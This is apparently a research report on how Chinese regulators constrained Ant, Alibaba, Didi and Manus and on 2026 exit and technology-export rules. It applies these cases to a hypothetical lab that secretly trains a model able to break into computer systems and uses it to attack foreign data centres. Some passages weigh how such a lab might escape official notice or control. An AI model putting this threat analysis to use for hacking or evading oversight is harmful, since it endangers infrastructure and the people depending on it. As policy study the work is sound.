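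Two days before that meeting, the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for pushing merchants to sell only on its platforms. The fine was 4% of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China and was based on Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law, according to the law firm CMS. Wolters Kluwer's *China’s antitrust penalty for Alibaba* reports that Alibaba received the regulator's objections on April 6 and waived its rights to comment, present a defence and have a hearing, so the regulator issued its decision four days later. Alibaba also had 60 days to appeal but accepted the fine almost immediately, according to JURIST's *China fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation’s largest antitrust penalty* (2021).

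Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. Two partnerships held 53.46% of Ant, one with 31.04% and the other with 22.42%. A single company ran both partnerships, and an agreement among its four owners let Ma decide how it voted. Alibaba's *Ant Group Announced Changes to Major Shareholders’ Voting Structure* describes how the owners ended that agreement and put each partnership under a separate company with five equal owners. Ma kept a fifth of the company that runs the larger partnership. China Banking News puts his remaining voting rights at 6.208%, which is a fifth of 31.04%.

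China Banking News attributes the change of control to regulators' efforts to force Ma out. Alibaba's filing mentions no regulator, and formally the shareholders only rearranged their votes. But the timing makes a purely commercial motive unlikely, because Ant's owners had been hoping to revive the listing and the change postponed it further. A company that changes controller must wait three years to list on Shanghai's main market, two on its technology board and one in Hong Kong (Chen 2023, *Chinese billionaire Jack Ma cedes control of fintech giant Ant Group*).

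The state also gained a stake in Ant's consumer lending unit. Regulators had just approved a plan to raise new capital that made a company owned by the Hangzhou government the unit's second-largest shareholder, according to TechNode (2023).

In July 2023 Ant received a final penalty of 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million) for breaking rules on consumer protection, payments and money laundering, among others. It had earned more than that in a single quarter, 9.6 billion yuan, according to Fortune (2023). The securities regulator said officials were moving to "normalised supervision" of such companies, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023).

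### Didi lists first and pays later

Weeks before Didi went public, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) suggested that it delay the offering and check its network security, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Euronews (2021). A person close to Didi said the company went ahead because investors wanted their payout. It listed on June 30, 2021, and raised $4.4 billion. Regulators were apparently surprised because they thought their warning had stopped the listing, according to *After Didi Fiasco, China Imposes Cybersecurity Reviews on Foreign IPOs* (Lemert and Runde, 2021).

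On July 2, the CAC's review office announced a cybersecurity review of Didi and barred it from registering new users during the review. The one-paragraph notice, translated by DigiChina, cites the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Cybersecurity Review Measures. The measures were an awkward fit because the version then in force covered critical infrastructure operators' purchases of network products and services, not share listings.

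According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the CAC ordered app stores on July 4 to remove Didi's app for illegally collecting personal information, a ground separate from the review. Didi promised the same day to comply. The order stopped the company from growing, but Caixin (2021) reports that existing passengers and drivers could keep using the app.

Regulators then asked Didi to delist from the New York exchange, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in November 2021, in a report carried by Fortune (2021). Didi announced in December that it would do so. Management told shareholders that Didi could not restore 26 apps or register new users until it completed the review, which required delisting, Feng reported in the South China Morning Post. Shareholders approved the plan on May 23, 2022, with about 96% of the votes cast, according to DiDi (2022). The company was by then worth about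 $7.2 billion, down from $80 billion around the time of its listing, according to Reuters' *China's Didi faces rocky path to growth after winning U.S. delisting nod*. Reuters' sources said that central leaders would have to approve the penalty and were too busy with the economy and Covid-19 to hurry.

The CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) on July 21, 2022. It also fined the founder and chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. DigiChina's translation of the decision lists 16 violations going back to June 2015, including the excessive collection of 107 million items of facial recognition data. The agency also accused Didi of "feigning compliance" and of handling data in ways that seriously affected national security, but it kept the details of those findings secret.

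Two of the main laws behind the fine, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, took effect only after the review had begun. The CAC dealt with this by treating Didi's conduct as a continuing violation. The Personal Information Protection Law greatly affected the size of the fine because it allows penalties of up to 5% of annual revenue. Didi's fine was more than 4% of its annual revenue, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022).

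### What the firms could contest

| Action | Legal basis | Speed | Room to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to Ant's listing, November 3, 2020 | Listing rules on qualification and disclosure | 10 days after Ma's speech | The order mentions no procedure |
| Fine on Alibaba, April 10, 2021 | Anti-Monopoly Law | 107 days after the raid | Comment, defence, hearing and appeal, all unused |
| Review of Didi, July 2, 2021 | National Security Law, Cybersecurity Law and review measures | 2 days after the listing | The notice mentions no procedure |
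| Removal of Didi's app, July 4, 2021 | Rules on personal information | 4 days after the listing | Didi complied the same day |
| Fine on Didi, July 21, 2022 | Mainly the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws | 386 days after the listing | The CAC said it had "fully heard" Didi's views |
| End of Ma's control, January 7, 2023 | No published order | 805 days after the speech | Nothing to appeal against |

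The fines involved the most legal procedure and probably mattered least. Alibaba's executives said its fine would not materially affect the business. The measures that changed the companies more were harder to challenge, because the company usually took the last legal step itself. Ant withdrew its offering and wrote its own restructuring plan. Didi's shareholders voted to delist, and Ant's shareholders rearranged their voting rights. Even Alibaba's fine came with an "administrative guidance letter" that went well beyond the conduct under investigation and required the company to report to the regulator for three years.

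Alibaba's decision to waive a hearing is the clearest evidence of how little use its legal rights were to it. A company facing a $2.8 billion fine would normally at least ask for a hearing. Alibaba presumably judged that contesting the fine would do it more harm than paying, since the same regulators would oversee it for years afterwards and Ant's restructuring was still under negotiation.

The deadlines in the rules also gave little protection. A cybersecurity review was supposed to take 45 days unless there were complications, but more than a year passed between the start of Didi's review and the fine. The delay harmed the CAC very little, while Didi lost new customers every day and its revenue fell by 13% in the last quarter of 2021.

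### Late, costly and partly reversed

Officials intervened quickly, but only after letting both companies grow for years. The CAC found that Didi's violations had begun six years before it acted. Zhang told The Strategist that Chinese antitrust authorities should have stepped in much earlier, and that for more than a decade they let Alibaba and Tencent buy other companies with little scrutiny. One reason was the offshore holding structure. Its uncertain legality worried foreign investors and also led the Ministry of Commerce to avoid examining mergers that involved it.

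The crackdown also hurt the economy. Zhang sees few if any benefits from it, and thinks it entrenched the large companies it was meant to restrain and drove investors away from consumer technology. When Ant received its final fine in mid-2023, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada observed that Beijing now wanted the private sector's help with a weak recovery and rising youth unemployment. Regulators had let Didi register new users again that January.

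In February 2025, Xi met leading private entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Ma has since publicly backed Alibaba's AI business. In August 2026, he spent more than HK$600 million ($76.5 million) on Alibaba shares to show his confidence in the business, according to a source quoted in Yicai Global's *Jack Ma Invests USD76 Million to Raise Stake in Alibaba, Source Says*. Ant now develops its own AI models, called Ling, and plans to list its international arm in Hong Kong, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *Ant Group's Quiet Return*.

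Officials evidently still needed successful founders, but rehabilitating Ma did not reverse the transfer of power, and he did not regain his majority of the votes in Ant.

### Punishment, risk or a swing of policy

Many people explain Ant's case as punishment for Ma's speech, which came ten days before the halt. The CAC's complaint that Didi had feigned compliance also suggests that officials resented being ignored as much as they feared for the data. If this is the whole explanation, officials would leave a respectful founder alone and move within days against one who embarrassed them. A founder planning in secret could then avoid intervention by praising the Party in public while the training run continued.

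However, regulators had begun to tighten the rules before Ma spoke. Euromoney's *Are new People’s Bank of China rules an anti-Ant thing?* reported in the run-up to the listing that the central bank would make non-financial companies with large financial businesses register as financial holding companies. Euromoney found the timing curious but thought the rule was long overdue. The restructuring plan also deals with ordinary financial worries, such as too much leverage and too little capital. An insulted official would have had little reason to care about the size of a money-market fund.

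On this second account, officials acted because the risks were real. If so, they would also act against a loyal lab whose model frightened them, provided they knew what it could do. But this account explains the content of the measures better than their timing. If Didi's data collection had been an emergency, the CAC would hardly have let the company keep serving existing users for a year, during which, the agency itself said, the violations continued. The foreign listing was more likely the urgent matter, because it might have exposed Chinese data to American regulators.

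Zhang (2024), in *High Wire*, offers an explanation for both the crackdown and the years of neglect. She describes a hierarchical, volatile and fragile system that swings between lax and harsh regulation. Information moves slowly up a rigid bureaucracy, so regulators tend to wait until a problem is serious and then find it hard to change course. Companies have little power to push back, and investors know this, so even a hint of tougher policy can make share prices fall sharply.

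Zhang applied this to AI in the interview, warning that the lax approach of the time could "sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow". Her account gives a lab the best chance of acting alone, because the lab could make a lot of progress before anyone senior paid attention. It also implies that the lab would get little warning when officials became stricter. Officials have enforced AI rules more strictly since late 2025, which may be the start of such a change, though so far this has mostly concerned labels and registration. The earlier crackdown on tech firms made AI more of a priority, because it steered private and state investors away from consumer apps and towards "hard" technology. Officials therefore have more reason to be lenient with AI labs than they had with Didi, but also more reason to watch them.

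The three explanations can all be partly true. Zhang's explanation best explains why officials waited so long, and the risks explain much of what they demanded. Ma's speech and Didi's disregard of the warnings probably determined when officials acted.

Didi's listing is also the best evidence in either case that a private firm can do something important against officials' wishes. Ant could not list without permission from a Chinese exchange, but Didi did not need the CAC's permission to list in New York, so it ignored the advice, raised the money and was punished afterwards. A lab whose AI could finish its work in two days might do the same. Officials have since become better at undoing finished deals, as the order to reverse the sale of Manus shows, but they could not reverse an attack that had already destroyed foreign data centres.

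In one respect, the comparison makes defying the state look easier for the lab than it would be. Didi had received only a suggestion, whereas officials who believed that a company was about to seize a decisive strategic advantage would probably send the police. Officials didn't need to go that far with Ma or Cheng, because both wanted their companies to keep doing business in China. Fines, removal from app stores and reduced voting rights were enough to make them comply, but would probably not deter a founder who expected to be beyond the state's reach within a week.

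## Manus and the sale to Meta that Beijing reversed

Manus had largely stopped doing business in China before officials acted against it, so removing its app from Chinese app stores, as they had done with Didi's, would have had little effect. It was headquartered in Singapore and had an American owner, Meta. Yet the NDRC ordered the sale reversed in April 2026, and by September Meta had given up the company.

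### From Beijing and Wuhan to Singapore

A Chinese disputes lawyer, writing for the legal publisher Chambers, has pieced together the corporate history. Founder Xiao Hong had been building software tools in Wuhan since about 2015. In April 2022 Xiao set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, whose engineers developed the early version of Manus. Xiao still held 28% of that company in early 2025. The business added a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., around 2023. There may also be a Cayman Islands holding company, but the lawyer could not confirm its name. A Wuhan branch also opened in 2022, according to 凤凰网's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (2026).

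Butterfly Effect released Manus, an AI agent, by invitation on March 6, 2025, about a month after DeepSeek became famous. Manus could browse the web, write code and work through a whole task on a cloud computer. Its chief scientist, Yichao Ji, called it "truly autonomous" (Fortune, 2025). Resellers were soon asking tens of thousands of yuan for an invitation code, according to *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* (宋, 2026).

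That spring the Silicon Valley investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round, at a reported valuation of about $500 million, and one of its partners joined the board. The Information reported that some other American venture capitalists criticised Benchmark for backing a company from Beijing, which they considered a national security risk. The company's leaders were meanwhile discussing a headquarters outside China. Osawa inferred in *Startup Behind Manus AI Agent Navigates U.S.-China Tensions After Benchmark Deal* that they did not want their Chinese roots to limit their business in the United States. They therefore seem to have wanted to leave at least as much because of Washington as because of Beijing.

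They moved the headquarters to Singapore by July, four months after the launch. By 宋's count, they dismissed all but about 40 of some 120 employees in China. The company also removed traces of itself from the Chinese internet, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million.

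Manus announced on December 29, 2025, that it was joining Meta. Neither company published a price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. A Meta spokesperson promised that Manus would have no continuing Chinese ownership and would end its services and operations in China, according to Fortune (2025). The Information reported that the sale closed before the end of the year.

### Eight months to undo it

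The Ministry of Commerce responded publicly on January 8, 2026, saying it would assess with other departments whether the deal complied with the rules on technology exports, data transfers, investment abroad and cross-border mergers. It did not announce that anyone had broken them.

In March the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being. The Chambers lawyer stresses that the newspaper described guidance, not a formal exit ban. The Ministry of Commerce said on April 2 that it was not aware of the matter. The evidence is thin, but executives already in China would have had good reason to treat such advice as an order.

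The NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the acquisition on April 27, 119 days after Manus announced it. The public statement was one line long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). In it, the office told the parties to revoke the deal but gave no reasons.

Meta maintained that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026) but did not contest the order. From the start of June, it shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for company projects. In an internal memo, Meta told its employees to move existing work elsewhere because it was "sunsetting" the product, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026).

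On August 11 Manus told users that it would soon be independent again and would delete data that some of them had created since December 29, the day of the Meta announcement. These users had until August 24 to download their work and could restore it from August 25 (Stanciuc, 2026, *China would not let Meta keep Manus*). Manus attributed the deletion to unspecified regulatory requirements in certain parts of the world. These may have come from the Chinese order or from other countries' limits on passing personal data to a Chinese-owned company. On September 1 Manus announced that it had resumed independent operations under its founders.

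### Who owns Manus now

财新网's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported on August 12 that Tencent and other original shareholders had bought Manus back from Meta. The founders had earlier tried to raise $1 billion for their own buyback. By mid-June the plan was for Tencent and two venture capital firms, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), to take part in a $2 billion purchase, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Meta had paid close to that amount.

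In October, Butterfly Effect raised more than $500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund adding to their holdings. In *Manus母公司蝴蝶效应完成逾5亿美元融资，腾讯、红杉中国跟投*, 张 puts the valuation at about $4 billion, twice that of the previous round. At that valuation, the new investment would amount to roughly an eighth of the company.

Manus therefore belongs mainly to Tencent and a group of investment firms that specialise in China, and the founders probably hold a share. The exact split is not public. Tencent was in talks in July to become a major shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026), but the reports on the October round do not give the size of its stake or list Benchmark among the investors.

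Manus is getting harder to describe as a Singapore company. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, which *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026) describes as Manus's parent, made the October announcement. All 17 jobs that the company advertised that day were in Beijing. It is building a product team for the Chinese market and looking for Chinese model makers to work with, although its newest products are still for users abroad. In June it was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, but it is unclear whether it has done so or what role the Singapore company still has.

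### The legal basis

The NDRC acted under the 2020 rules on reviewing foreign investment for national security. Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI under those rules. Zhou explains that a foreign investor must file before it takes control of a business in certain sensitive sectors, including important internet services and "key technologies". Control can mean a majority of the shares or enough influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

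Reviewers have 15 working days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, which they can extend. Without an extension, all three stages can take 105 working days, or about five months. Reviewers can clear the investment, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. If they prohibit an investment that has already gone ahead, Article 12 of the rules requires the investor to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation. The Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final, so the parties cannot seek administrative review or sue.

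The parties have some chance to bargain before then, because they can consult the office, answer its questions, change the deal or withdraw it. The Chambers lawyer infers that the prohibition probably followed failed talks. That is plausible after almost four months, but the published decision contains no mention of talks.

It is much less obvious why these rules should cover an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. The Foreign Investment Law defines foreign investment as activity inside China, but it includes investment made "indirectly", and the lawyer thinks officials relied on that word. They also prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than a particular company's shares. On this reading, the product, its technology and its team were a single project that began in Beijing and stayed the same project after it was re-registered abroad, so Meta indirectly invested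 in China by taking control of it. Zhou reaches a similar conclusion from the principle that regulators put substance over form.

Both lawyers are reconstructing reasons that the NDRC has never given. The argument has a gap, because the decision does not name any business inside China that came under Meta's control. The Beijing company is the obvious candidate, but no public document shows that Meta acquired any part of it. The reasoning also has no clear limit. If technology stays Chinese because engineers in Beijing wrote the first version, a founder cannot know how many years or rewrites it would take for that to change. The Chambers lawyer concedes that the boundary is blurred.

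American officials have used their own investment rules in a similar way. In 2020 they ordered ByteDance, whose parent is a Cayman Islands company, to sell TikTok's American business because of an acquisition it had made in 2017. That case had a closer connection to the country giving the order, since ByteDance had bought an American company and served American users. ByteDance was also able to challenge a later law forcing a sale, though it lost in the Supreme Court, while nobody could challenge the Manus order in a Chinese court.

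### What made the parties obey

A Chinese regulator's decision has no direct legal force in Singapore or California. The penalties that Zhou lists for disobeying one, such as a mark on a company's credit record, would do little to deter Meta. The state's power over the people and companies involved probably mattered more.

The two executives are the clearest example. Officials can detain a person in Beijing regardless of nationality, but they cannot detain a Chinese citizen in Singapore. The executives' presence in China therefore mattered more to the state than their nationality or where Butterfly Effect was registered.

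Officials could also put pressure on some of the early investors. Tencent does most of its business in China under licences that regulators can withdraw, so it could hardly ignore the NDRC. Benchmark had already paid out its proceeds from the sale to its own investors, according to The Information, and recovering them would have been slow at best. Money from Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG solved this problem, because they could buy the company from Meta at about the old price. It is not known whether officials asked them to. They may have needed little persuading, since the company's valuation doubled within months.

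The technology's origin gave officials a legal argument but little practical power, since the code and most of the team had already left.

Meta had its own reasons to avoid a dispute with Beijing. Its social networks are unavailable in mainland China, but Chinese companies buy a lot of advertising on them to reach customers abroad, and officials could make that harder. Those advertisers were worth far more to Meta than Manus was. This probably influenced Meta's decision, which the company has not explained. Meta may also have seen little point in keeping a team whose leaders might be unable to travel.

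### How much the move abroad achieved

The move failed to free Manus from Chinese control. Its founders lost the sale they had chosen, and the company is now hiring in the city it left. 宋 concludes that Manus ended up with less say over its fate than anyone else involved. Wendy Chang of MERICS, a German research institute on China, sees the case as a turning point that shows Beijing will not tolerate "Singapore-washing", in which Chinese technology firms move to Singapore but keep ties to China. China Money Network, which reported Chang's view, adds that China rarely reverses completed acquisitions.

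But Manus had only partly left China. Some of its leaders were there in March 2026, its original company still existed in Beijing, and Chinese investors had owned part of it until the sale. Zhou argues that moving to Singapore will not help any business that remains Chinese in substance. One case cannot support a rule that broad, because officials have not yet had to enforce such an order against a company whose investors, founders and founders' relatives were all out of their reach.

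The timing also shows how much a firm can do before the state responds. Li reported the move to Singapore as soon as it happened, in *Manus AI flees China for Singapore following US$75 million Benchmark round*, yet officials took no public action for about half a year, and the sale closed before they stopped it. Meta owned Manus for about five months before it separated the two companies' data, and deleting users' files cannot remove what its engineers learned in that time. The Chambers lawyer accepts that a deal of this kind can almost never be undone cleanly.

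This delay was several times as long as a lab abroad would need to complete a private exit, if its model was ready. However, officials were following a procedure designed for commercial sales, and they would presumably move faster in an emergency. It is unclear what they could do to a lab in Singapore. The order against Manus worked because the people and companies who received it had something to lose in China, and it still took four months to carry out.

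### An agent maker and a frontier lab

Manus built software that directs other companies' models, most of them Western, through the steps of a task. It has never trained leading models itself. 宋 considers this software fairly easy to copy and thinks the company's value lies in its product design and its early lead with users. In September 2026 Manus introduced its own agent framework, Cascade, which calls on specialised abilities only when a task needs them. This cut running costs by 32% in the company's internal tests, but Cascade is not a model either. Manus therefore could not have made a private exit even if Beijing had not intervened, because the companies that supplied its models could have withdrawn access.

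Beijing reversed the sale of Manus, which did not own a leading model, so it would very likely fight harder over a company that did. The Chambers lawyer sees the order partly as a warning to other founders not to build a product with Chinese resources and then sell it to a large American company. Officials would have more reason to send that warning over a sale of DeepSeek or Moonshot, and they would also want to protect the technology itself.

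Reversing a sale would work less well for a frontier lab, though. Manus consisted mostly of shares, staff and user accounts, which its buyer could return. A frontier lab's most valuable possession is its model weights, which can be copied. Reversing the sale would bring back any researchers willing to return, but the foreign buyer could keep a copy of the weights, and Chinese officials would have no reliable way to check. The state would therefore need to act before the weights left China.

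A frontier lab would also find it harder to leave China than Manus did. Manus's engineers could work almost anywhere, because other companies ran the models they used. A lab that wanted to keep training new models would need thousands of chips in its new country and the government's permission to use them. If the lab had already finished a powerful enough model, it would need only enough servers to run that model, which are much easier to rent.

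Officials would probably also notice a frontier lab's departure sooner. Few people had heard of Butterfly Effect before March 2025, and it left within four months of becoming famous, but DeepSeek's founder had met Xi Jinping before Manus was released. The half-year in which officials let Manus leave is therefore a poor guide to how much time they would give a leading lab.

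## The 2026 rules on people and technology leaving China

Well before Meta gave up Manus, officials began to close the route the company had taken. The July 2026 rules cover investment abroad, and a tax notice now covers offshore trusts, which wealthy founders often use. *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, treats these measures and a new border regulation as parts of one policy on cross-border activity. The controls that matter most for an AI lab are those on its models and the people who build them.

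### Permission to travel

In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek became famous, the press reported that some of its staff had to hand in their passports. An employer that keeps a passport makes travel difficult, but a ban on leaving the country is a government decision that border officers enforce once they are notified. Song and Guan draw the same distinction for public officials, whose employers may also hold their travel documents.

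China has long restricted travel by people with sensitive knowledge. Earlier limits applied to university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state-owned companies, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026). Some chip engineers have also faced them for years. An executive at a well-known AI chip company said its staff with access to secrets need strict approval even to visit Hong Kong, according to *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (星島日報, 2026).

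In 2026 the limits reached leading AI staff at private companies. Bloomberg reported in May that officials were requiring senior specialists at Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site that summarised Bloomberg's later reporting, dates these restrictions to the start of the year.

On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives would also need Beijing's permission to travel, even for a short trip. Government agencies had begun telling founders of well-known start-ups and heads of strategically important companies about the wider restrictions. Bloomberg's sources expected officials to add more people to the list over time.

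According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), the rule did not ban all travel by these people, and it was unclear whether it covered the relatives of everyone on the list. The chip executive's family could still travel freely, and the children could apply to study abroad, so officials seem to be deciding case by case. The evidence comes from unnamed sources. No published rule requires AI staff or their relatives to ask for permission, so an engineer may not know about the requirement until an official calls.

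Control over families can give founders who are allowed to travel a strong reason to come back. A founder attending a conference in Singapore, for example, may have to leave a spouse and children in Hangzhou. The policy could also drive away some of the people it is meant to keep. Bloomberg suggested that specialists with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before they know enough for officials to stop them.

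### The State Council's border regulation

On June 29, 2026, the State Council approved a regulation on entering and leaving China. Premier Li Qiang signed it on July 22 as Order No. 841, and the government published it on July 31, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). It took effect on September 15. Most of its 19 articles concern ordinary matters such as travel warnings, visas and the agencies that help people with paperwork.

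Article 4 is the one that could stop an AI engineer. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text with an English translation. The article lists three grounds for refusing to let a Chinese citizen leave:

| Ground | Who decides | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
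| Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province once an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| Breaking rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Ministry of Commerce and other State Council departments | No term given |

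The three-year limit does not apply to exit bans imposed on technology grounds. An engineer who sent an unreleased model's training code to a friend in Singapore could face a ban with no end date, while a ban for forging a passport application would last three years at most.

Lawyers disagree about whether officials must show that a person has broken a rule before banning them from leaving. Song and Guan argue that they must, so nobody can lose the right to leave merely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for trade controls, reads Article 4 as a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of the export rules. The article's wording favours Song and Guan because it requires both a violation and a possible danger.

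That reading would give an engineer little protection. Under Article 12 of the older Exit and Entry Administration Law, State Council departments can already stop any citizen from leaving if they decide the departure may endanger national security or interests, without having to find a violation. It is also easy to break the technology rules by accident. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access, portable devices or even conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad. For example, a researcher who explained a training method to someone over dinner in Singapore might have exported it under these rules.

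Officers can also stop a departure under Article 3. Travellers must give true and lawful reasons for their applications, and officers may ask for documents and electronic data to check those reasons. If a researcher claimed to be going on holiday but was travelling to a job interview at a foreign lab, officers could refuse permission because the claim was false.

A researcher who settled abroad and became a Singaporean citizen would fall outside Article 4, because it applies to Chinese citizens and China does not recognise dual nationality. However, CISTEC points out that the older law also lets officials stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects in a criminal case or if another law or regulation forbids their departure.

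Article 6 requires whoever decides on a ban to tell the person in writing about the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge it. It does not name a body to hear the challenge or set a deadline for a ruling. It also allows officials to withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, which they could easily claim in a case about a powerful unreleased model. The engineer might first learn of the ban at passport control and would struggle to contest it without knowing the reasons.

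According to a machine translation on the brokerage site Webull, the official explanation is that some people illegally transfer technology after leaving the country, which endangers industrial and technological security. Song and Guan accept the stated aim of balancing openness with security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, was more sceptical. In an AFP report published by The New Indian Express as *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong said the activities covered "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that only actual cases would show outsiders how officials used the power. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University thought the rules signalled that China would act against leaks in sensitive areas.

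Both could be right, since a vague power is also a signal. An engineer who does not know where the limit is will probably stay well inside it, so officials may rarely need to issue a formal ban.

### Which models the draft export catalogue covers

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine, according to the Ministry of Commerce's notice (2026). The draft would ban the export of 14 of the technologies and require a licence to export the other 26.

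The prohibited AI technologies include large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service (华尔街见闻, *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术*, 2026). Core data is the most sensitive class under the Data Security Law. The prohibited list also includes high-performance agents made specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, and technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code.

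The restricted list covers more ordinary commercial work. Models with more than 2 trillion parameters and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would need a licence, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists voiceprint recognition and the design of chips built in stacked layers.

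A model's parameter count is easy to check but is a poor guide to what the model can do. A lab might train a model with 1.5 trillion parameters that outperforms an older one with 3 trillion, and this entry would not cover the better model. The entries on malicious code and software flaws come closer to controlling dangerous abilities, but officials would have to test a model, or trust its maker, to know whether it had those abilities.

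The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it reaches people abroad:

| Route to foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app, online software or API (a connection that lets other programs use the model) | Outside the controls on model exports |
| A light version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls on model exports |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the catalogue |
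| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| The Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other local deployment abroad, such as on a customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The Ministry of Commerce said in published answers to reporters that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a company in Berlin pays to send questions to a model in Hangzhou, only questions and answers cross the border, but if it installs the model on its own servers, the weights have left China. The ministry expects automatic licences to let companies export almost as soon as they declare.

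The Hangzhou lab's model for breaking into computer systems would probably fall under the entry on software flaws, and perhaps under the prohibition on malicious code. But the lab planned to attack from its own servers and would not have to transfer the technology to anyone abroad, so the catalogue would affect the plan only if the founder wanted to move the model out of China first.

Consultation on the draft closed on November 15. The ministries gave no date for the final catalogue, and their temporary registration rule lasts until the catalogue takes effect.

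### Registration and the July talks

Since October 16, companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export any technology in the draft, even though the new entries are not yet final. The duty applies when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
- licenses technology held in China for use abroad;
- lets the technology's owner or actual controller become a foreign party; or
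- falls under another case that the ministry names by notice.

The rules also cover exports that had started but were not complete on October 16. A sale like Manus's would come under the rule on changes of owner if the company's technology was on the list and still counted as being in China. The ministry would then have known about the sale before the buyer took over, instead of responding ten days after the announcement.

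The company decides whether its technology is on the list. If it is, the company enters the details of the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price on the ministry's website. The notice does not require the company to wait for approval, or set out grounds on which officials can reject a registration. The ministry says it wants to learn what companies plan to export and to guard against risks. But registration lets officials telephone the company before the export, and it could come to work as an approval, as the CAC's chatbot filing does.

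DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within six days of the duty taking effect. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, announced on October 22 that both had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Their models were already available to foreigners, so registration did not open a new market for them.

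The announcement is good evidence that an open release can pass through the system within a week, and that officials expect companies to register such releases. It is weaker evidence of how officials would treat a model that worried them. News of the draft had just alarmed foreign users, which gave a state-affiliated account a strong reason to publicise two successes, and officials would be unlikely to publicise a refusal.

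In July the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about a stricter policy that might restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The October draft does not do this, because it does not restrict websites, apps or APIs.

The companies may have changed the officials' minds. The Ministry of Commerce acknowledged listening to major firms before publishing the draft, and foreign customers bring those firms a lot of business. But as with the chatbot rules of 2023, ministries responsible for economic growth may have wanted the same thing. Officials may also be keeping the stricter policy for later. They could carry it out without issuing any rule, by asking three or four companies to close foreign accounts.

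The July talks are also relevant to whether a lab could keep a breakthrough secret. Officials discussed unreleased models with the companies that make them, which gave them a way besides chatbot filings to learn what exists. The report does not show that officials had seen test results or knew what any particular model could do, but a founder invited to such a meeting would have to decide how much to disclose.

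### Why Beijing wants the controls

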